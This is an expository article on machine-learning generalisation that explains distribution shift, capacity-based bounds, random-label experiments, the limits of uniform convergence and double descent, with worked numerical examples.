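# Generalisation under distribution shift and the limits of classical overfitting theory for large models

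## Training error, test error and deployment error

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's success on examples that were not used to train it. A spam filter, for example, is trained on old emails but has to classify new ones. Statistical learning theory limits how much better a model can perform on its training examples than on new ones, if both come from the same source. Deployment data usually come from a different source, a problem known as distribution shift. Classical theory also predicts that a model with too many adjustable parameters will memorise its training examples and perform badly on new ones, but this often doesn't happen with modern neural networks, even though they are very large.

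Both difficulties bear on a practical question: given an error rate that somebody has measured, what error rate will users meet?

### What a fresh test set establishes

A model is a function that takes an input x (an email, say) and returns a prediction of its label y (spam or not spam). A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers. Training error is the average loss over the examples the model trained on. Population error is the average loss over the whole population of possible examples, which nobody can compute because nobody has the whole population. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) uses the older statistical names "empirical risk" for training error and "risk" for population error, and describes most of supervised learning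 as a search for the function that makes empirical risk small.

To relate training error to test error, theorists usually make the iid assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht's textbook illustrates this with a survey that picks each respondent uniformly at random from the full roll of eligible American voters. Real surveys do not achieve this because some people are unreachable and others decline to answer. Populations also change over time. For many machine-learning problems, it is hard even to define the population, and Hardt and Recht give the example of taking a random sample of spoken English sentences.

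When the assumption holds, the average loss on a fresh test set is an unbiased estimate of the model's source error, which is its population error on the source distribution P that the training data come from. This is because the test set is drawn from P after the model has been fixed, so the expected loss on each new example equals the source error. Because the examples are also independent, the standard error of the measured error rate is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true error rate and m is the number of test examples. For a true error rate of 6% and 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, so 95% of such test sets would give a figure within half a point of the true rate. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about 1.5 points.

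Training error is a biased estimate of a model's error on new data, because the training procedure selected the model for its low loss on the training examples. This bias is hard to detect from the training data alone. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that an underfitted model has high error on its training data, while an overfitted model has very low error there. Practitioners therefore usually set some data aside for testing.

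### Two ways to split deployment error

Let Q be the target distribution, the one the model meets in use, and let deployment error be its population error on Q. Adding and subtracting the source error gives an identity:

Deployment error = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap

The generalisation gap is source error minus training error. The shift gap is deployment error minus source error.

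People who choose between models seldom look at training error, though. They look at a reported score on a test set, and very often the developers have consulted that same test set many times while deciding which version to keep. A second identity starts from the reported figure:

Deployment error = reported test error + test-reuse gap + shift gap

The test-reuse gap is source error minus the error on a test set that has already guided choices about the model.

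Suppose a model gets 1% of its training examples wrong and has a reported test error of 5%, a true error of 6% on the source distribution and a deployment error of 15%. The generalisation gap is then 5 points, the test-reuse gap 1 point and the shift gap 9 points. Deployment error equals training error plus the generalisation and shift gaps (1 + 5 + 9), or reported test error plus the test-reuse and shift gaps (5 + 1 + 9). A buyer who relied on the reported 5% would see three times as many errors as expected, and the change of data would account for nine of the ten extra percentage points.

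Both identities here are tautologies, as Hardt and Recht say of their own version of the split, which stops at the source distribution. They hold for any model and any pair of distributions, with or without the iid assumption, and become informative only when someone bounds or measures one of their terms. A small gap is not good in itself, since a predictor that always answers 0 has almost no generalisation gap but is almost always useless. Gaps can also be negative. For example, a speech recogniser trained on noisy telephone calls may do better in a quiet office.

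The terms are worth separating because they respond to different remedies, and reducing one sometimes increases the other. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies nearly the same split to language models, calling the part due to shift the "extrapolation gap". In its account, harder training examples widen the generalisation gap and narrow the extrapolation gap, so the best difficulty balances the two. A larger dataset shrinks the generalisation gap and moves that balance towards harder examples, a change that the total error alone would not explain.

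The split that starts from a reported score is modelled on *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks and asked why accuracy fell on them. They divided the difference between old and new scores into an adaptivity gap (the test-reuse gap with the sign reversed), a distribution gap and a remainder due to chance in sampling the new test set. They calculated that with 10,000 images, this remainder is at most about one percentage point in either direction at 95% confidence. They call it the "generalization gap", a much narrower concept than source error minus training error. In the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, by contrast, "generalization error" means the whole expected loss on a random future example, not a difference between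 errors.

The worked example assumed a source error of 6%, but in practice that figure has to be estimated. An old test score and a deployment score give only the difference between them, here 10 points, and not how much of it comes from test reuse. Recht and colleagues make the same point about any single model, which is why they compared many. A fresh sample from P, if anyone could still draw one, would provide an estimate of the source error, but with a test set of 1,000 examples, a one-point test-reuse gap would be hard to tell from chance.

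Classical overfitting theory addresses only the generalisation gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) summarises the theory's question as how large a sample must be before minimising training error comes close to finding the best available predictor for the population. This question involves only P. The usual answers bound the generalisation gap using capacity, a measure of how many different functions a class of models can fit. In the worked example, a theorem that capped the gap at 5 points would be correct, but the user would still face an error rate of 15%. Any claim about the other 9 points requires an assumption about how Q relates to P.

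### Three ways for the data to change

A distribution over pairs of inputs and labels can be written as P(x) times P(y | x), which means drawing an input and then its label, or as P(y) times P(x | y), which means drawing a label and then an input with that label. In each of the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while P(y | x) stays constant. Suppose a phone app that names garden plants was trained on photographs taken at noon in June, and in November its users send pictures of bare stems at dusk. The plants' names haven't changed, but the app saw few pictures like these in training. Covariate shift hurts performance on inputs the model learned to handle badly. A model that already gave the best possible answer for every input would still be the best possible model after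 the shift.

Label shift is a change in how frequent the labels are while P(x | y) stays constant. For example, a program that tells flu from the common cold by symptoms might recognise 95% of flu cases but mistake 20% of colds for flu. If half the patients have flu in January, its error rate is 12.5%. If only one in twenty has flu in July, the error rate rises to 19.25%. The symptoms of each illness are the same in both months, but colds, which the program misclassifies more often, make up a larger share of cases in July.

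Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. A program that predicts from floor area and street whether a house will sell for more than £300,000 will make mistakes after ten years of rising prices, even if the houses haven't changed. *Ponzi schemes as a demonstration of out of distribution*, a forum post, gives a more severe example. Early investors in such a scheme receive regular payouts, financed by later investors' deposits, until new investors run out and the payouts stop. A forecast that the payouts would continue would have been correct on any number of held-out records from the good years, whereas new examples from the same period would expose ordinary overfitting.

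These categories are idealised and overlap. In the flu example, a cough is less likely to mean flu in July than in January, so by Bayes' rule P(y | x) has also changed, even though flu still produces coughs in the same way. Real deployments tend to mix all of these shifts. The broader term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers any data from a distribution other than the training distribution.

### What people mean by overfitting

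Researchers use the word "overfitting" for each of the gaps, and for at least one thing that is not a gap. In the textbook sense, given in Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, it means fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. For example, a model has fitted noise if it has learned the real pattern but also that one mislabelled photograph of a cat is a dog.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Training-set overfitting is the difference between training and test accuracy. Test-set overfitting is the difference between test accuracy and accuracy on the underlying distribution, and it arises when researchers tune their models to one test set. Recht and his co-authors considered test-set overfitting more important, since the aim is to do well on unseen data, and they treated distribution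 shift as a separate explanation for falling accuracy. Schmidt, one of the co-authors, later listed distribution shift as one of "Three Forms of Overfitting" in the lecture slides *Generalization bounds, scaling, multimodal models* (2023), next to test error in excess of training error and the reuse of test sets. In this sense, a model overfits to its context when it learns patterns that hold where its data came from but not elsewhere.

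Definitions of overfitting vary. *What is overfitting?* (2021) collects adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting from the literature and finds that it is often unclear which basic concept these terms refer to. According to the paper, the most widely agreed concept compares training error with test error, or with the lowest error any predictor could reach, and leaves the modeller to decide how large a difference is acceptable. It also matters whether overfitting means fitting noise in the training set or having a large generalisation gap on new data, because in large models one can occur without the other, though classical intuition treats them as the same.

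So "overfits" could refer to 5 points, 1 point or 9 points in the worked example, and each meaning suggests a different fix.

### Large models and the life of a language model

Whether a model is large depends mainly on how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) it has for each training example. Schmidt gives this ratio for several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images. A plain network with one hidden layer has 1.2 million parameters, or 24 per image, and a more modern design called Wide ResNet has 179 per image. Such models are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Under an older rule of thumb, a model should have fewer parameters than training examples.

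Developers of language models enlarge the model, the dataset and the computing budget together because training loss then falls predictably, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts. A language model can have billions of parameters and still train on more words than it has parameters, so the number of parameters per example does not apply directly as a measure of its size.

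A large language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. The label is the token that came next in the text, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic check accepts. The model is then deployed, and users send it requests that the developers did not write.

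The identities apply at each stage, but P is a different distribution each time. A question about an obscure tax rule may resemble thousands of pretraining documents but nothing in the post-training data, so whether it counts as out-of-distribution depends on the stage. The loss also changes between stages. Every term in an identity has to use the same loss, so subtracting a pretraining loss in log-probability from a share of wrong answers in deployment gives a meaningless number.

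Generation adds a distribution shift that the model itself causes. During pretraining, the model always predicts from genuine text. In use, it continues from its own earlier output, so a mistake in the third line becomes part of the input for the fourth. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) derives error bounds for step-by-step reasoning that account for shifts between the training and target distributions of individual steps. It relies on a separate reduction for the drift of the model's own output, and notes that this reduction is not a distributional guarantee.

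The test set is also less reliably unseen than in the classical picture, where the researcher splits one dataset and trains from scratch on one part. Evaluators of a model trained on web crawls generally do not know what its training data contained. If that data included test items, the reported "test error" is partly training error, and the unbiasedness argument fails. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, objects to iid testing of generative models even when it is done properly. It argues that random splits put near-copies of training examples into the test set, whereas people who ask whether such a model generalises want to know how it handles wholly new inputs. A clean iid test still gives an unbiased estimate of source error, so the objection is mainly that source error may not be the quantity anyone needs.

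## Capacity bounds and why they are uninformative for large networks

When a training procedure selects a model for its low training loss, the model's training error tends to be lower than its source error. Classical bounds give an upper limit on this bias, and the limit grows with the number of models the procedure could have picked.

### The bound for a finite class

Take a single model, fixed before anyone has looked at the n training examples, and count errors with the 0-or-1 loss. Its training error is then an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that this average falls far below its expected value:

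P(source error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Training, however, chooses among many models after seeing the data. Suppose it chooses from a finite class H containing |H| models. Each of them has a chance of at most exp(−2nε²) of showing a gap of ε or more. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any model in H shows such a gap is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

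generalisation gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The guarantee covers every model at once, so it covers whichever one the training procedure produces, regardless of how that procedure works. This is the idea of uniform convergence. A two-sided version, which also limits how far training error can exceed source error, only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ).

The bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, so choosing among a moderate number of models loosens it only slightly. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 0.55 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million.

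A neural network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 222 million. With 50,000 training images, the bound is √(222,000,000 / 100,000), or about 47. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing it to 1 would take 111 million images, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 44 billion. With only 50,000 images, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points would limit the network to about eleven such parameters.

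The theorem still holds for this network, but its bound of 47 is uninformative because it allows a gap of 0.9 as well as one of 0.05. Good performance by a huge network doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits how large the gap can be. Part of the looseness comes from the union bound, which adds up the models' chances of failure as if no two failures ever coincided. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight make nearly identical mistakes, but the calculation counts them separately.

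### Classes with infinitely many models

If the parameters are real numbers, H is infinite and ln|H| is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting labellings instead of models. On n inputs, yes-or-no classifiers can produce at most 2ⁿ different labellings, however many classifiers there are. A class "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. A line can split three points in all eight ways, provided they don't all lie on one line, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

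Once n exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings grows only as a power of n, so its logarithm can replace ln|H| in the earlier bound. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) quotes the textbook result that, for a class of VC dimension d, C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to keep every gap below ε, where C is a universal constant. The gap is therefore at most of order √(d/n) for fixed δ. For neural networks, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the usual rough form of the bound as √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters. This bound becomes vacuous once there are as many parameters as examples.

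Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin tosses. Give each training input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, find the model whose predictions agree best with those labels, and average over many rounds of tossing:

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The empirical Rademacher complexity R(H) is 0 for a class with one model and 1 for a class of ±1 classifiers that can reproduce every labelling of the n training inputs. For ±1 classifiers, the generalisation gap is at most R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is therefore vacuous when R(H) = 1, because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

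This measure depends on the actual inputs and can stay small for a class with very many parameters, as long as something else restricts the class. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on inputs of length at most X, the complexity is at most BX/√n in any number of dimensions. Bounds of this type cover support vector machines, which can have infinitely many parameters. The analogous bounds for deep networks are weaker. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that they contain one norm factor per layer, and these factors multiply as depth increases.

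### The U-shaped curve

Capacity also shaped the standard picture of how test error varies with model size. Under squared loss, a model's expected error at a given input splits exactly into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the true mean of y and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Noise is the scatter of y around its true mean, which no model can remove. A straight line fitted to ten noisy points from a curve misses the curve in much the same way for every sample, so it has high bias and low variance. A ninth-degree polynomial passes through all ten points and changes greatly with each new sample, so it has low bias and high variance.

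On the classical view, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows, because falling bias dominates at first and rising variance dominates later. The sum of the training error and a capacity bound follows a similar curve, because the training error falls and the bound rises as the model class grows. Nagarajan lists the practical advice that accompanied this view, which was to use a model with few parameters, penalise large weights (a form of regularisation), or stop training before the fit is perfect.

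Only the bias-variance decomposition is a theorem. The U-shaped test error curve depends on the further assumption that variance keeps rising with model size, which often fails for large networks. Their test error can fall a second time beyond the point where the model fits the training data exactly, a pattern known as double descent. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) goes too far when it treats complexity bounds as predicting that a smaller model class will always generalise better, because lowering an upper bound on error doesn't necessarily lower the error itself.

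### Networks that fit random labels

One possible defence of the classical account is that real networks have less capacity than their parameter counts suggest. Perhaps gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce training loss, cannot reach weights that memorise arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and replaced every training label with a random class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" throughout training. They then trained standard networks with the same training settings they had used for the true labels.

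The error rates below, in per cent, are for networks without explicit regularisation.

| Network and data | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
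| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47 | 40.20 | 4.80 | 99.89 |

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with random labels. Most of the networks fitted these labels perfectly or nearly so, but they learned nothing that carried over to new images. Random guessing would give a test error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. The networks could even fit images of pure noise, and these runs started converging sooner than the ones with random labels, possibly because noise images differ from each other more than two photographs of cats do. When only a fraction of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

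The experiment rules out capacity alone as the explanation because random labelling changes nothing that a capacity measure depends on. The small Inception network had the same architecture, number of examples and images in both runs, so |H|, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity each have the same value for both. Any bound based on one of these values must be at least 90 points, the gap with random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. For this network, which has 1.65 million parameters, the finite-class bound is about 19, or 1,900 points. Rademacher complexity is defined for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but Zhang and colleagues expected the same behaviour in related two-class problems, which would put the complexity close to its maximum of 1.

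They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, places one hidden unit's threshold just before each projected point, and solves for the output weights one at a time. Each unit is active only from its own point onwards, so it can correct the output there without changing the output at points already fitted. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this takes about 102,000 weights, while the networks in the experiment had more than a million.

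Regularisation improved generalisation but does not fully explain it. Switching it off raised the small Inception network's test error on CIFAR-10 from about 11% to 14%, and Inception V3's on ImageNet from about 22% to 40%. Even then, Inception V3 classified about 60% of test images correctly, far better than chance among 1,000 classes. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With two common regularisers on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet failed to converge on random labels under a penalty on large weights.

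*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses "effective capacity" for the size of the set of models that the training procedure can reach. The experiment with random labels shows that this set includes memorising networks. But it leaves open the possibility that training on real data stays within a much smaller set, and a bound for that set alone could be tight.

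### Restricting the class to what training finds

Many researchers tried to describe this smaller set by the size of the trained weights, or by their distance from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. For each tenfold increase in training data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5 because the weight norms in them grew with the dataset. Larger batches improved the bounds' behaviour, so the growth is not universal. Where it occurs, it is a worse defect than a large constant, because more data would not fix it. More recently, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as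 generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. For language models, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity are often vacuous too.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any choice of class could make the method work. They considered the smallest useful class, which contains only the models the algorithm produces from a collection of training sets that together have probability at least 1 − δ. Two-sided uniform convergence requires each of these models to have nearly the same error on the source distribution as on every dataset in the collection, including datasets it was not trained on.

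In their main example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right about an example whenever y times its output is positive. When D is much larger than n, this product can be worked out by hand:

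- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing, because the new noise vector is nearly at right angles to all the old ones. The answer is right.
- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the example's own noise, stored in the weights, contributes about 32. The total is 36, and the answer is right.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

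This classifier has almost no source error and zero training error, but it misclassifies every example in the noise-reversed copy of its training set. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed copy is as likely to be drawn as the original. The collection cannot exclude all the reversed copies, because every training set is the reversed copy of another and only a share δ can be left out. At least one remaining model therefore has 100% error on a remaining dataset.

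Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, if D is large enough, the linear classifier's generalisation gap is at most ε while the tightest possible two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. They give a similar proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. Their evidence for an ordinary network is experimental. They trained one with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on fresh test data was low.

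Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that networks trained on photographs or text also behave this way, but these results do not show it. In their conjecture, gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training points. They leave open whether uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation.

### Replies to the impossibility result

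In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with very few parameters and a small, valid bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound concerns a different classifier from the one that gradient descent produced. Negrea and colleagues turned the idea into a general method by accounting for the difference. For any surrogate model Q, the original model's gap is the sum of three terms:

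(source error of original − source error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of original)

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and Q can come from a better-behaved class than the original.

They illustrate the method with strings of bits, say 100 bits long, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are ones. Their learner misclassifies only the strings that are missing from the training set but whose flipped versions, with every bit reversed, are in it. With n training strings, it makes at most n mistakes among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, but it is almost certain to get everything wrong on the flipped copy of its training set, so uniform convergence fails. The surrogate averages over random replacements for the first k bits of each training string. On average, it has the same source error as the original learner and a slightly higher training error. With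 50,000 examples, their bound on the original learner's expected gap is about 0.7 for k = 20 and about 0.0006 for k = 30.

This reply accepts the impossibility theorem and gets around it. Its weakness is that it requires finding a suitable surrogate and controlling the two outer terms by other means. Negrea and colleagues could do both because they specified the data distribution themselves.

Another reply is that the troublesome datasets in Nagarajan and Kolter's example make a good classifier look bad, while users worry about the reverse. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far source error can exceed training error, would ignore those datasets, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that their theorem doesn't cover such bounds. A one-sided bound holds trivially for the class they chose, because every model in it has a source error of at most ε and so can't exceed its training error by more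 than ε. But this is circular, since defining the class this way requires knowing that its members have low source error.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removed the circularity by requiring the bound to work for at least two distributions with opposite true rules, since the designer of a bound doesn't know the true rule in advance. One-sided bounds then fail as well. Suppose we reverse the signal in every training example, keep the noise and the labels, and train a new classifier on the result. It relies so heavily on memorised noise that it also classifies the original training set correctly, yet it is nearly always wrong on fresh data from the original distribution. This time the training error is misleading, and the one-sided bound has to be close to 1. Because this stronger conclusion depends on the stronger requirement, it extends Nagarajan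 and Kolter's theorem without correcting it.

In the same paper, Glasgow and colleagues prove that good generalisation is possible in this regime without uniform convergence. Their proof uses the margin, which is how far the classifier's output lies on the correct side for its worst training example, relative to the size of the weights. They show that in a linear problem, and in a two-layer network learning a quadratic rule, any classifier with nearly the largest possible margin has almost no source error if the signal is strong enough. A classifier with half that margin may fail completely. Classical margin bounds cannot capture this abrupt change because they improve smoothly as the margin grows.

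A classifier with nearly the largest margin has to mix a component that learned the signal with one that memorised noise. The memorised component can dominate on the training set and make uniform convergence fail, but it has little effect on a new input, whose noise is unrelated to it. The proofs need more input dimensions than training examples. The network result also excludes the ordinary ReLU activation, because the range of signal strengths that allows generalisation without uniform convergence disappears in that case. Gradient descent on a nonlinear network is not guaranteed to reach a solution with nearly the largest margin.

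## How a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well

A model that fits noisy labels exactly has stored the noise in its weights. How well it predicts on new inputs then depends on how strongly that noise affects its answers. The noise can ruin the predictions or barely change them, and its effect doesn't simply grow with the size of the model.

### A second descent in test error

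In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues enlarged models well past the size needed to fit all their training data. Their main example used N random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen waves computed from the pixels of an image. Training adjusts only the weights on these features, so it amounts to linear regression with N inputs.

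When a model was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, test loss first followed the classical U as the number of features, N, increased, then climbed to a sharp peak at N = 10,000. This is the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example exactly, and at that size it could not classify new digits at all. With still more features, test loss fell again and ended below the bottom of the U. Belkin and his co-authors called the whole curve "double descent". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to work about three decades older.

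A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve. Its threshold was at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), which is the number of training examples multiplied by the ten classes. By the same calculation, a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet. Many ImageNet networks were smaller, so Belkin and colleagues thought the classical U-shaped curve described them better. The calculation is only rough, however, because Inception V3 fitted nearly all the random ImageNet labels in Zhang's experiment with far fewer than a billion parameters.

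### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

Past the threshold, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, but they give different predictions on new inputs. Implicit bias is the training procedure's tendency to reach some of these exact fits rather than others, even though no term in the loss function favours them.

Linear regression shows how gradient descent can arrive at one exact fit out of many. A model with two weights is trained on one example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so if it starts at (0, 0), it can only reach multiples of (2, 1). The only exact fit among those is (2, 1), which is also the shortest weight vector that fits exactly. Its length is about 2.24, compared with 5 for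 (0, 5) and 2.5 for (2.5, 0).

The argument applies to any number of examples and weights. If gradient descent starts from zero, the weights are always a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the minimum-norm solution, meaning the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A run that started at (0, 5) instead would stay there, since the training error is already zero.

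Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to this preference for small norms. A larger set of features contains more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. When they fitted ten points on a line with 40 random features, the weight vector had a scaled norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the fitted curve looked much smoother. Smoothness helps if the true relation is smooth, which seems to hold for images of digits, but no theorem guarantees it for every dataset.

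### Why the error explodes at the threshold

At the threshold, usually only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and it has to fit all the noise too. Suppose the training inputs happen to vary by only 0.01 along some direction, while new inputs vary by 1. To fit a label error of 1 along that direction, the model needs a weight of 100, so its predictions on new inputs will be off by about 100. Such a direction nearly always exists when the number of features p is close to the number of examples n. With far more features than examples, the model can spread the same correction over many small weights.

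For independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the expected harm from label noise has an exact formula. It is σ²p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and σ²n/(p − n − 1) above it, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples it gives these values:

| Number of features | Added squared error from noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
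| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

The formula also shows how more data can make predictions worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect by holding the number of features fixed and varying n. With 1,000 features, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 990 raises the noise term from 1σ² to 110σ², because the larger dataset brings the model close to its threshold. The share of the signal's variance that the fit misses drops from 50% to 1%, but total error falls only if the signal's variance is more than about 220 times that of the noise.

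A model can have low sensitivity to noise and still predict poorly. In the last row of the table, the minimum-norm fit misses 90% of the signal because it spreads the signal over 10,000 equally important features as thinly as it spreads the noise.

### Deep networks, longer training and larger datasets

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same peak in networks then in common use. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, from very narrow ones up to the usual width of 64, for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10. In the main experiment, they gave 15% of the training images wrong labels that stayed fixed throughout training. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error reached zero, and fell again.

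Without added label noise, CIFAR-10 produced a plateau at the threshold instead of a peak. CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, produced a peak even with its original labels, as did translation models trained on a few thousand sentences. The authors think label noise stands in for anything in the data that the model family can't represent well.

To locate the peak, they defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error on average. Unlike VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, this number depends on the labels and on how long training lasts. The peak appears where it is close to the actual number of examples, so there are several ways to cross it:

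- A wider network fits more examples. More label noise or data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) makes the examples harder to fit and moves the peak towards wider networks.
- A network that trains for longer fits more examples too. For a wide ResNet18 on noisy labels, test error fell, rose and fell again during a single run, and with 10% label noise it could finish lower than at its first minimum. For medium-sized networks that only just reached zero training error, it was best to stop early.
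- A larger dataset raises the number of examples that the network has to fit. When Nakkiran and colleagues went from 4,000 to 18,000 translation examples, Transformers of some sizes did worse on test data. For five-layer image networks near the threshold, four times as much data brought no improvement.

These results come from models trained to completion. Stopping training at the best moment removed most of the effects, though a peak survived for ResNets on CIFAR-100, and no experiment with optimal stopping showed extra data hurting performance. The paper's general hypothesis is also hard to refute as it stands. It predicts that added complexity helps when the effective complexity is "sufficiently" below or above the number of examples, but the paper gives no figure for "sufficiently" and sets the cut-off for "nearly zero" error at 10% by rule of thumb.

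### Does the second descent survive a better count of complexity?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran Belkin's experiments on models other than neural networks and concluded that double descent appeared because the horizontal axis combined two ways of adding parameters. In the decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more leaves. Once the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error follows a U or an L shape when parameters are added in only one of these ways. The second descent begins where the experimenter switches from the first to the second, and Curth and her co-authors could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

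In linear regression the switch is less visible. They prove that the minimum-norm fit with more features (p) than examples (n) is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step uses the inputs alone to compress the features into n combinations, and the second fits n weights by ordinary least squares. Past the threshold, extra features improve the compressed set while the number of fitted weights stays at n. By alternating between the two ways of adding features, they produce curves with several peaks, some of them well away from p = n.

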